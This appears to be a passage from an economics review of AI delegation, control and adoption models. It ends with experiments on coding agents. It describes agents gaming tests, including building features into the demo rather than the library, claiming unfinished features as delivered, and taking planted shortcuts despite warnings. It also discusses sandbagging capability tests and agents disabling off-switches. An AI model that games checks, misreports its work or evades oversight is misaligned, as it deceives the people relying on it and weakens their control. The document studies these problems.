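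The theorem does not establish how soon the harm arrives. A firm that runs a short trial may see the proxy and the real benefit rise together and stop measuring before they diverge. A more capable agent would probably reach that point sooner. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among works that discuss limiting a system's power to optimise.

One remedy is to make the agent leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any rise in the proxy is a real gain. But in the table, freezing diversity and well-being at 7 uses almost all the resources and leaves no way to raise the proxy. It is also hard to tell an agent to leave alone attributes that nobody has listed.

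Alternatively, the principal can revise the proxy at regular intervals. Each time, she chooses the attributes that would benefit her most if they received slightly more of the limited resources. At the start those are revenue and engagement. When all four scores reach 5, for a total of 20, the attributes matter equally and she should stop the agent. This works only if the agent changes the world slowly enough for people to react and never reduces an omitted attribute without raising the proxy. If it might destroy things without raising the proxy in proportion, the safest policy in the model is to switch it off immediately.

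Combining the remedies works better still. At each step, the agent trades off only the attributes that matter most and least, leaving the others unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to the best possible state, again under assumptions about diminishing returns.

The weak point is that the principal must know what is happening to the attributes she left out of the proxy to revise it at the right moment. Yet the paper describes community well-being as extremely challenging to measure, which is a good reason for a designer to have left it out.

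### Why an agent might leave its off-switch alone

Revising an agent's goal also requires the agent to allow the revision. An agent with a fixed objective has a reason to resist, because it cannot achieve that objective once somebody switches it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which an agent would prefer to keep its off switch working.

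The agent in this model can take an action at once, bypassing the person in charge, or propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the agent off. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The agent aims only to maximise U, but it isn't sure what U is.

Suppose it believes that a payment is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. If the person always judges correctly, she allows the good payments and blocks the bad ones, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The agent therefore gains 5 by waiting. In general its incentive to wait is

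Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0},

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U. If she always judges correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either way. The reason is the same as for the landowner who learns the facts before building: the person's answer is useful information, and here it costs nothing.

The incentive to wait disappears if the person is too unreliable for the agent's level of certainty. Suppose she gets the same share of good and bad payments wrong. With the figures above, waiting is better if she errs less than about 36% of the time. But if the agent becomes 99.9% sure that the payment is good, acting alone is better once she errs more than about 0.5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the toddler shouldn't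 have an off-switch because the car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

A clerk who approves every request gives the agent no information, so the agent does equally well whether it waits for her answer or acts at once. If delay set back its aims even slightly, it would have a reason to stop asking, even though she would still have the formal authority to refuse.

A designer could strengthen the agent's incentive to wait by making it less certain, but too much uncertainty would make it less useful. In the simulations, the agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Uncertainty beyond that level reduced its usefulness, and the loss was steeper when the agent had more actions to choose from. This is the simplest form of the trade-off between capability gain and control, and it gets worse as the agent's work becomes more complicated.

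The original analysis of human error assumed that beliefs follow a bell curve and that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of error. A second limitation is that the agent can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

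A larger difficulty is that the agent in this game has no aim of its own. Its only objective is to satisfy the person's preferences, which it is uncertain about. If training has instead produced an agent that values completed payments for their own sake, the theorem does not imply that it would wait. Designers can try to build an agent that meets the theorem's assumptions, but a firm buying an agent cannot assume that its developer has succeeded.

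### When delegation is worth it

People often delegate to someone whose interests differ from theirs, such as a financial adviser who charges fees. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when it is sensible to delegate to an AI agent in this way. They answer that this depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the delegator's, and its reach, meaning the actions and opportunities available to it.

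A principal who is willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent must trust its judgement totally, even if it shares all her values. By a 2021 theorem of Kevin Dorst and colleagues, this means that for any quantity X and threshold t, if she learns that the agent expects X to be at least t, she must expect X to be at least t too.

If the principal's and agent's values may differ, the condition is stricter. Herrmann and colleagues prove that the agent must share every preference between two actions that the principal would have after learning the agent's beliefs and values. A single disagreement breaks the condition, because some future task might consist of exactly that choice.

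Delegating one class of decisions requires much less. Suppose the principal may have to decide whether to buy a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and she thinks the chance of rain is 50%. Her agent always forecasts either 60% or 40%, but it is underconfident, since rain always follows a 60% forecast and never follows a 40% one. Letting the agent decide is at least as good as deciding alone, whatever the price of the ticket. She should therefore delegate the whole class, even though at 90p the agent would turn down a ticket that she would buy if she knew it had forecast 60%.

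A firm can make the same comparison with money. In this invented example, an employee earns the firm 5 per task, and an agent succeeds nine times out of ten.

| Who does the task | Result if it goes well | Result if it goes badly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | – | – | 5 |
| Agent with wide permissions | 10 | −50 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 |
| Agent with narrow permissions | 8 | −10 | 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 10 = 6.2 |

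With wide permissions, the agent is worth less than the employee. Narrowing the permissions reduces the gain by a fifth and the loss by four fifths, which makes the agent the better choice even though it is no more accurate or better aligned. The firm also needs less confidence in the agent, because the success rate it must exceed to beat the employee falls from 92% to 83%.

An approval step could do better than either, but only with a good reviewer. If she never made a mistake and her time were free, wide permissions would yield 9 per task. If she got one case in five wrong, the yield would fall to 6.2, the same as for narrow permissions with no reviewer.

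An agent's greater reach can also be a reason to delegate to it. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and each opens a box if its average payoff isn't negative. Alice has access to three boxes, which bring her an average of 0.67 each. Bob has access to the same three and two better ones, and he averages 1.90. Alice should therefore delegate to Bob, and she would still gain if he charged a modest fee. An agent that can search every supplier's catalogue overnight has this kind of advantage. But greater reach can also give an agent worse options, as the wide permissions do in the table.

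Herrmann and colleagues propose a score that adds up the losses from wrong decisions, including missed opportunities, and subtracts the gains from right ones, rather than comparing average earnings directly. Firms should be careful with this score because it can favour delegation even when delegating loses money. In another of their examples, Alice pays Bob $50 to decide whether to open a box containing −$400, $25, $100 or $225, after he has ruled out one of the wrong amounts. The score favours delegation. But if Bob follows the rules they give him, he earns her only about $23 on average before his fee, so she would do better to leave the box shut. The score misleads because it counts money that Alice never won as a loss, which makes leaving the box shut look worse than it is.

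They also assume that both parties hold consistent beliefs and maximise expected utility, which they concede is rarely true in practice, particularly for systems built on neural networks. A firm might instead learn from experience by delegating some tasks, keeping others and comparing the results. They note that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

### Limits for an agent of unknown type

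The table assumes the firm knows that the agent's success rate is 0.9. In practice, the firm may not know how often the agent succeeds, what it wants or what it can do. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) treat the agent's preferences and capabilities as unknown in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, which they mark as preliminary.

In these models, an agent can hide an ability but cannot fake one. A system that can write malicious code can deliberately fail a test of that ability, which researchers call sandbagging, but a system without the ability cannot pass. The firm decides in advance how rewards and permissions will depend on test results. These terms must make it worthwhile for the agent both to perform honestly in the test and to obey afterwards. They must also deter the agent from hiding an ability to get better terms and then using it.

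Suppose a firm lets an agent decide how much to spend on a job and can only set a cap. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1,000. The agent finds out the right amount but prefers to spend more, and the firm's loss grows with the square of the difference between the amount spent and the right amount. Lowering the cap reduces waste but blocks more necessary purchases. The best cap is £900 if the firm knows that the agent wants to overspend by £100, and £700 if it knows the figure is £300.

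Now suppose that the weaker of two agents overspends by £100 and the stronger by £300. A firm that gave them caps of £900 and £700 after testing would be paying the stronger agent to do badly in the test. It can do no better than a single cap for both, and the test has gained it nothing. With b as the overspending in thousands of pounds, the best common cap in thousands is

1 − √(average of b²),

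or about £776 if the two agents are equally likely.

If the stronger agent is instead the better aligned one, testing lets the firm do as well as if it had known everything from the start. The stronger agent earns a higher cap by showing what it can do, and the weaker one cannot imitate it.

How useful such tests are therefore depends on whether misalignment rises or falls with capability, and the delegation model does not show which. This matters for developers' safety policies, which typically require stricter safeguards for systems that score higher on dangerous capabilities. A system that aimed for more freedom would have a reason to score low, and AI models have underperformed on purpose in experiments.

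Misalignment and ignorance both enter the same formula through the average of b², which equals the square of the average bias plus the variance of the bias. The firm should therefore tighten the cap for an agent it doesn't understand, just as it would for one it knows to be badly aligned. Improving alignment makes improving understanding more valuable, and vice versa. For example, a better aligned agent gets more freedom, so the firm gains more from understanding what the agent will do with it.

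Bergemann and colleagues also find that more "interpretability" can make the firm worse off, but this follows from their definition of the word as a training method that leaves less spread around the same average bias. A cap limits the harm a strongly biased agent can do, so the firm can benefit from a wide spread that includes some well-aligned agents. Learning a particular agent's actual bias could not hurt the firm in this way, because the firm could ignore the finding and keep the common cap.

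The framework extends to several agents. In one design, a weak monitor observes how biased a stronger agent is and chooses that agent's reward from a menu. A suitably constructed menu gets the firm its ideal outcome whatever biases the two agents have. Such results depend on rewards that cost nothing and that the agents reliably pursue. Most of the framework's results show only that good behaviour is one stable outcome, possibly among several, and deterring collusion between agents is left to later work. A reward can also depend only on what the firm can measure, so an incomplete proxy remains a problem however well the firm designs the incentives.

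### Costs outside the firm

All of these models measure the success of delegation by the principal's payoff, which leaves out externalities such as suppliers' losses from misdirected payments. Suppose that each failure of the agent with narrow permissions also costs other organisations more than 12, while the employee's work costs them nothing. The firm still delegates to the agent, although the firm and the other organisations combined would be better off with the employee. Better alignment with the firm would not necessarily help, since an agent that served the firm perfectly would also ignore the other organisations' losses.

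*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* counts an AI system as misaligned if its reward function differs from the "true welfare of relevant humans", who could include people outside the organisation that owns the system. If they include a supplier who goes unpaid, an agent can do exactly what its owner wants and still be misaligned. The owner has no reason to care about that kind of misalignment in any of the models.

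Aghion and Tirole mention outsiders only in a remark about legal liability. They describe a view, increasingly popular among lawyers at the time, that courts should hold directors and parent companies more liable when they supervise fewer activities, because supervising fewer gives them more real authority. Applied to AI agents, this view would let a firm reduce its liability by giving each supervisor more agents than she can check, even though doing so would also cause the firm to lose control of them.

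The models also treat each delegation as a separate decision and leave out what happens when many firms delegate at once. For the firm in the table, an average of 6.2 may be enough to justify delegating. A government would also need to know whether the bad tenth of outcomes would occur at different times in different firms or in all of them at the same time.

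## Models of how fast and how widely to adopt

A firm that regrets handing a task to an AI agent can often take the task back. Doing so may be much harder for a whole economy, because the people who knew the work have left and every supplier and customer has come to expect an agent. Several economists have therefore asked how quickly a society should take up a risky technology, and which sectors should go first. Their answers differ widely, mostly because they assume different kinds of harm.

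### Starting slowly to learn about the damage

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which every sector starts with an old technology. A new technology arrives that improves faster but may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers continuing damage, and some of those sectors cannot switch back to the old one. The damage grows as the technology improves, because a more capable tool does more harm when somebody misuses it.

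As in Fisher's model of land development, waiting brings information, because each year without a disaster makes it a little less likely that one is coming. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch as soon as

Q₂ − Q₁ > μλη × [Q₁/(ρ − g₁) + (δ − 1)Q₂/(ρ − g₂)].

The left side is the extra output from switching now, where Q₁ is the quality of the old technology and Q₂ is the quality of the new one. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if so, and η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket adds up what a trapped sector loses from then on, which is the output of the old technology plus any damage beyond the output of the new one. Damage is δ times the new technology's output, the two qualities grow at rates g₁ and g₂, and ρ is the rate at which people discount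 the future.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back to the old one. The two technologies start out equally good, the old one improves by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. With these figures, the rule gives the following path.

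| Year | Chance that a disaster is coming | Sectors switched if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year | Sectors switched if it improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts with the least dangerous sectors and speeds up only once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. The long initial wait is partly due to the assumption that the new technology starts out only as good as the old one, so switching early gains almost nothing. If the new technology began 50% better and improved by 2.6% a year, about 12% of sectors should switch at once and the last should switch after about 29 years.

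The last column shows that adoption of the faster-improving technology should start earlier but, surprisingly, take longer to reach every sector. Its damage also grows faster, and because it is expected to produce so much in the distant future, a few years' delay matters little compared with permanent damage. This holds only if damage exceeds what the technology produces. For sectors with smaller damage, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner, though still gradually.

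These decades-long periods are illustrations, not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20% by doubling the median answer in a survey that asked AI experts about existential risk. They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate however many people use the technology. They acknowledge that early use might teach people more, which would favour trials in a few sectors. A larger problem for AI is that years without a disaster count as evidence only if the danger stays the same. Ten safe years with agents that draft invoices would tell us little about the risk from a much more capable agent introduced the year after.

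### Why firms adopt too early, and how to slow them

A firm in this model follows the same rule but counts only the damage it bears itself. In one illustration, it counts the square root of the true damage, so it treats damage of four times its output as twice its output. As a result, with the slower-improving technology, 92% of sectors have switched by year 30, although only 29% should have. The last sector switches in about year 31 instead of year 43.

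Firms may also adopt the technology in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. Suppose a social network would cause 5 units of damage and bear only 1 of them, while a toolmaker would cause 2 units and bear both. The network adopts first, although it should adopt last. A uniform tax on using the technology delays both firms without changing their order.

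A separate tax for each sector could correct the order as well as the pace. It would charge each firm for the expected damage that it ignores,

μλη × (δ − γ)Q₂/(ρ − g₂),

where γ is the damage that the firm counts. But the government would have to estimate both kinds of damage for every sector. If it knows only roughly which sectors are the most dangerous, it can forbid the technology there until a set date and leave the other sectors free. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox. They prove that if firms in every sector undercount the damage, some sandbox improves on having no regulation.

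The choice between a uniform tax and a sector restriction therefore depends on who bears the damage. If the most harmful uses also do the most damage to the firms that adopt them, firms already switch in the right order, and a uniform tax can slow them to the right pace. If the most harmful uses are profitable, only a sector restriction can make firms adopt them last. Using both policies is better than using either alone.

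Regulation may have drawbacks that the model leaves out. Gans (2024), who also studies the best rate of AI adoption, cites research in which patenting on implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability law would be extended. A government that announces vague future restrictions might discourage useful products long before they prevent any harm.

### How much extinction risk growth can justify

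In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should stop using an AI technology that makes people richer but might kill everyone. The answer depends heavily on risk aversion, which here means how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

Suppose that AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Suppose also that people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. A society that uses AI for T years and then stops wants the highest value of

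e^(−0.01T) × u(c),

where the first term is the probability of surviving and u(c) is the utility of consuming c, measured against today's level. It should continue as long as

10% > 1% × v(c),

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. This ratio starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, and society should stop when it reaches 10.

| Risk aversion | v(c) | Rise in consumption before stopping | Years of use | Total extinction risk accepted |
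|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 6 + ln c | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

Jones likewise finds that with log utility, the gains can justify a 1-in-3 chance of extinction, but that the acceptable risk in his models is much lower when risk aversion is 2 or more. With log utility, another 10% of income is worth the same to a billionaire as to a clerk. With a risk aversion of 2, utility has a ceiling. In one example, utility is 6 today, and unlimited wealth would raise it only to 7.

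The ceiling also limits the risk people should accept in a single gamble. Notes by Markus Academy (2023) on a talk by Jones give the highest acceptable risk as one minus the ratio of utility without AI to utility with it. Here that is 1 − 6/7, or about 14%, even for infinite wealth. The limit is lower if people already value their lives highly or if the economy would have grown well without AI.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than extra consumption does. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research quotes Jones as saying that halving mortality raises it from 4% to 25% or more. This is because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption, and someone who would otherwise die of an illness has less to lose by taking the risk.

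This model is hard to base a policy on because moving one parameter from 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable risk from 1 in 3 to 1 in 25. The result also depends on the planner's ethics. According to the Markus Academy notes, a planner who adds up everyone's welfare treats the death of 10% of people and a 10% chance of everyone's death as equally bad. Many people would disagree, because humanity could recover from the first but not the second.

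The model is more useful for comparing benefits. Unless people are barely risk-averse, ordinary economic growth justifies little extinction risk, but large medical advances might justify more. If so, a government could reasonably accept more risk from an AI system that searches for drugs than from one that processes invoices. Society can also spend money to reduce the risk. The slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) list a later paper on how much it should spend.

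### Rivals who cannot afford to wait

A single planner can stop when the risk gets too high, but this is harder for a developer with competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which makes it more likely to finish first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays the finish.

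If more firms share the same total resources, they spend more of those resources on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical market size, firms race even when reaching AGI has negative expected value for them.

Two firms may race to build AGI even if both would prefer that nobody built it. In an invented example, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that costs each firm 50, whoever wins. Otherwise the winner earns 4 and the loser earns nothing. Winning is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 50 = −1.4 on average, and letting the rival win is worth −0.1 × 50 = −5. Both firms therefore keep racing, although each would get 0 if nobody built AGI.

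Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. A cap on computing power might therefore reduce the danger in one market and increase it in another. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer can each help in some circumstances, but a government cannot use the model to work out which circumstances it is in. The model also concerns the race to build AGI, so it applies only loosely to firms deciding whether to deploy an existing agent, where one failure usually leaves the other firms in business.

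In *The Suicide Region*, Tan finds similar pressure between countries. Standard investment theory predicts that investors wait when uncertainty is high, yet the United States and China have accelerated their AI investment while acknowledging that it could lead to a global catastrophe. Tan models this as a contest in which each side moves early to preempt the other.

### Losing influence without a rebellion

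All of these models involve a sudden disaster. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence without one. They think current trends and incentives could be enough, even if no AI system turned hostile and no single advance transformed the economy.

The argument starts from the fact that institutions have had to take people into account partly because they needed them. Firms need workers, and governments need officials and taxpayers. Suppose a bank replaces its loan officers with an agent that makes fewer bad loans, and a city council replaces its benefits staff with one that answers the same day. Both save money, and both can switch their agents off. But an applicant refused by both no longer has anyone to persuade, and no official can resign in protest at a cruel policy. A bank that went back to human loan officers would have higher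 costs than its competitors. Each decision made sense for the organisation that made it, but neither organisation can easily restore the influence people have lost.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that preventing this would take research, regulation, international coordination and major changes in society.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on work with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products, and the diffusion of those products through society. He sees a big gap between models and products, and warns that testing a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful. He and Kapoor expect diffusion to be slow because organisations have to rearrange their work and learn what they can trust. They also think firms have good reason to keep control, since an agent that ignores instructions is not worth buying. If they are right, much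 of the gradual adoption that Acemoglu and Lensman recommend would happen without a regulator.

This reasoning offers an answer to Kulveit and colleagues, because slow diffusion gives voters, courts and unions time to notice that people are losing influence and respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, which it says share the assumption that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption is open to doubt, since people who were losing their jobs and their say might well vote to slow the technology down while their votes still counted.

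Kulveit and colleagues can reply that their scenario is already a slow one, so slowness cannot refute it. Firms also have reason to keep control only where their own interests are at stake. A bank has good reason to stop its agent from making bad loans, but almost none to preserve an applicant's chance of persuading a person. *AI is not normal technology* makes a related objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that impacts may arrive gradually at first even if AI is not a continuation of past technologies, but adds that their policy conclusions may still be correct.

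The commercial argument is convincing for harms that quickly hit the firm itself, such as a wiped database, but much weaker for a loss spread thinly across the public. The disempowerment argument does not establish how many deployments would be too many. A government could start with something measurable, such as whether organisations that use agents could still do the work without them, and at what cost.

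### Which aims survive competition

Competition may also change the AI systems themselves. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which machines make both consumer goods and new machines, copying their own software into each new one. For example, an ordinary machine might make one replacement and two units of goods in its lifetime, while a copying error creates a machine that makes 1.01 replacements and 1.99 units of goods. If firms cannot tell the two apart, the faulty line grows about 145-fold relative to the ordinary one over 500 generations, and a line with a larger error grows faster.

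Markets can prevent this if buyers can read every machine's software perfectly. The price of faulty machines then falls, so firms that own them have less reason to give them electricity. But if buyers' information is even slightly imperfect, the only stable outcome is an economy that makes only machines and leaves people with no goods. Smaller errors are harder to detect, and as an error shrinks, the market's penalty shrinks faster than the advantage in copying.

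The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the people in this model can respond only through prices and the electricity supply, not by repairing the software or recalling a faulty line. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a blog post about an earlier draft, suggests that rising production costs would make it harder for machines to keep multiplying, and that the model should allow richer contracts between people and machines. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) calculates that selection may also take many human generations if the favoured type starts out rare or has only a small advantage. Good behaviour early on is therefore weak evidence of what will last.

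In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) asks whether AI agents could keep one another in line without any human control. He simulates 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops, which have to trade to make beer. Each farm then decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. A language model makes every decision by following the farm's constitution, a short list of principles that it revises after each round. In each round, 40 farms die, and the farms that invested most in expansion are the most likely to replace them and pass on their constitutions.

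Chassang compared four starting constitutions, running each ten times for 100 rounds. Altruists return at least half their beer to humans and trade with anyone. Enforcers also refuse to trade with farms that do not commit to returning 40%. Norm enforcers go further and refuse any partner that is not equally selective about its own partners. Pragmatic norm enforcers share less with humans and relax their trading rules when other farms are not sharing.

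| Starting constitution | Beer produced | Beer given to humans | Share given to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 17,016 | 2,371 | 14% |
| Enforcer | 15,787 | 3,412 | 22% |
| Norm enforcer | 13,034 | 3,472 | 27% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 13,162 | 4,334 | 33% |

The pragmatic farms produced 23% less beer than the altruists but gave humans 83% more, so total output would have been a poor measure of human benefit. Sharing still declined under every constitution. In the first three groups, it averaged about 6% over the last 20 rounds.

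A simplified version of the game shows why strict enforcement fails. Enforcers who give away half their beer have only half left to expand with, and they trade only with one another. Once selfish farms make up more than a third of the population, they grow faster and take over. Pragmatic enforcers avoid this by behaving selfishly while they are in the minority.

The simulation depends on agents that can read their partners' constitutions, which real firms might want to keep secret. It also needs many independent producers, since a dominant firm would have little to fear from a boycott. Chassang still draws a practical lesson from how doctors hold some antibiotics in reserve. He suggests keeping the models that monitor AI agents more capable than the agents in wide use, so that those agents cannot adapt to them in advance. Firms would have to give up some capability gain, because the newest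 models would not go into general use immediately.

### If people can undo the harm

The slow start in Acemoglu and Lensman's model depends on irreversible harm. If every sector could switch back when a disaster came, each should adopt the new technology as soon as it produced more than the old one. If a tenth of sectors could not switch back, instead of half, the first sector should adopt the slower-improving technology in about year 6 instead of year 18, and the last in about year 22 instead of year 43. A government that wanted faster adoption could therefore require firms to stay able to switch back, for example by retaining staff who can still do the job. This works only if people recognise the disaster promptly, as they do in the model.

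Jones's low limits likewise apply to a harm that nobody survives. A 1% yearly chance of an event that halved consumption for one year would reduce each year's consumption by about 0.5% on average, which is small compared with growth of 10%. In the race between developers, firms could learn from a failure that everyone survived, and courts could hold somebody liable for it. But safety work would still slow a firm down, so competition could still make its systems more dangerous.

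Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence depends on people being able to correct mistakes as they appear. Kulveit and colleagues describe changes that each look reversible but may not be reversible together. One firm can rehire clerks as long as other firms still train them, but if every firm has let its clerks go, there may be nobody to hire. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may likewise be unable to roll back chatbots found to harm learning. Yet in their model, a sector's chance of being unable to switch back does not depend on how many other sectors have switched. If wider adoption raises that chance, each firm that switches creates another externality by making it harder for the rest to go back.

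## Experiments on systems that pursue their own objectives

In the models of delegation, an AI agent may pursue something other than what its principal wants. Experiments can show whether agents depart from their instructions, how often, and under what conditions. But experimenters see only what an agent does and writes. An agent that departs from its instructions may have a misaligned objective, or it may have misread them or lacked the skill to follow them. Most of the experiments use programming tasks, because researchers can run a program and check whether it does what the agent reported.

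### Passing the tests without doing the job

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave two commercial coding agents an interactive data table to rebuild in a different programming framework. One agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and the other on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each had to deliver a library, a set of parts that other programs could reuse. Ma and colleagues checked the result with 222 tests of how the table behaved.

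The tests ran on a small demonstration program, because a library does nothing visible until a program uses it. An agent could therefore pass by writing a feature such as sorting directly into the demonstration program and leaving the library empty or unused. In a third of the runs, the agents had no access to the tests. In another third, they could run the tests, but their instructions included a warning not to treat passing as the goal. In the rest, they could run the tests and received no such warning.

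| Agent | Access to the tests | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs with a main feature missing from the library or unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 165 to 189 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude | Yes, with a warning | 222 in every run | 0 of 3 |
| Claude | Yes, no warning | 222 in every run | 2 of 3 |
| GPT | None | 148 to 173 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT | Yes, with a warning | 161, 221 and 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT | Yes, no warning | 221 or 222 | 3 of 3 |

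Agents without access to the tests built real but incomplete libraries. Agents with access scored almost perfectly, but in seven of their twelve runs the library did not do all the required work. In one GPT run, Ma and colleagues disabled the library's code for resizing columns, and the program still passed all 29 resizing tests because the demonstration had its own copy of that code. The agent's closing message had listed the feature as delivered. The GPT agent that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them, and it built a genuine library.

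Access to the tests also helped some runs. Four of the six Claude runs with access produced a working library that passed every test, which no run without access managed. However, these agents skipped work that the tests didn't cover, such as packaging the library for release. Ma and colleagues do not call any of this cheating, since the tests were accurate and the agents satisfied them. The tests were an incomplete proxy. Eighteen runs on a single task are enough to show that commercial agents can behave this way under ordinary instructions, but not how common the behaviour is.

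*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how often agents take shortcuts, with seven agents and 180 planned runs for each. The agents had to build statistical models that predict a value from a table of data, and each task contained a planted shortcut. In one task, the same users or devices appear in both the training data and the public test, so an agent can score well by looking up each user's earlier results, which doesn't help with new users. In another, the agent can copy answers from near-identical records. In the third, the answers are random, so an honest agent should report that it found no pattern.

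The agents took the shortcut in 57.1% of runs. Rates ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, although Kimi's low figure partly reflects runs in which it recorded no experiments. Agents took the shortcut far less often on the coin-flip task (16.3%) than on the lookup task (82.5%).

The behaviour in half of these runs could be innocent. The instructions asked only for a high public score, and looking up a returning user's history is sensible if the same users will come back next month. The other half are harder to excuse because the instructions warned against these shortcuts. Agents took them in 54.0% of runs with the warning, compared with 60.2% without it. Misunderstanding explains little of this, since six of the seven agents mentioned the shortcut or questioned the method in at least 88% of the runs where they clearly used it. Language models judged the runs, but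 when Prasad and colleagues had a model from an unrelated family judge them again, it put the rate at 59.5%.

### Conditions that raise or lower the rate

Wording made much more difference in an earlier experiment. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) told agents to follow written instructions but altered the programming tests to contradict them, so an agent could pass only by disobeying. On one set of short tasks, GPT-5 passed 92% of the time under the loosest wording and 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from over 85% to 33%. Strict wording helped less on longer tasks that were closer to real software work, where GPT-5's rate fell only from 66% to 54%.

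Letting agents flag a problem for a person and stop worked better on these longer tasks. GPT-5's rate dropped from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. This supports Zhou and colleagues' proposal that an agent should be free to ask a person. The lack of this option may also explain why warnings had so little effect in the experiment by Prasad and colleagues, where the agent had to keep raising its score until time ran out.

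Other precautions reduced legitimate performance as well as cheating. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the original, honest tasks. Letting them resubmit after a failure raised both the honest pass rate, from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate, from 33% to 38%. A firm that lets an agent keep trying until its work passes should expect a similar trade-off, but will have to measure the size of it for itself.

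Good scores can also be more misleading on longer tasks. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small file reader to an entire operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature separately, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as they would in real use. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, and a hidden one might join them, group the rows and filter the groups in one query. Nearly every agent passed the visible tests. The largest gap between visible and hidden pass rates was 21 percentage points on tasks below 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines, meaning that a program could pass every visible test and fail every hidden one.

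Zhao and colleagues treat this gap as a measure of gaming, but an honest attempt whose parts don't fit together would produce the same gap. Some cases were clearly gaming, such as one agent's 2,900-line "compiler" that merely stored the answers to the visible tests. For most of the others, the scores don't show whether the cause was a misaligned objective or poor engineering, though a firm that relies on the visible tests has the same faulty program either way.

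### How cheating distorts the measure of gain

An agent that cheats on tests looks more useful than it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent attempts 100 tasks and passes the firm's tests on 80, solving 50 and cheating on 30. A real solution is worth £50, and a false one costs £20 to find and redo. Judging by the tests, the firm would gain £4,000 (80 × £50). It actually gains £1,900 (50 × £50 − 30 × £20), less than half as much.

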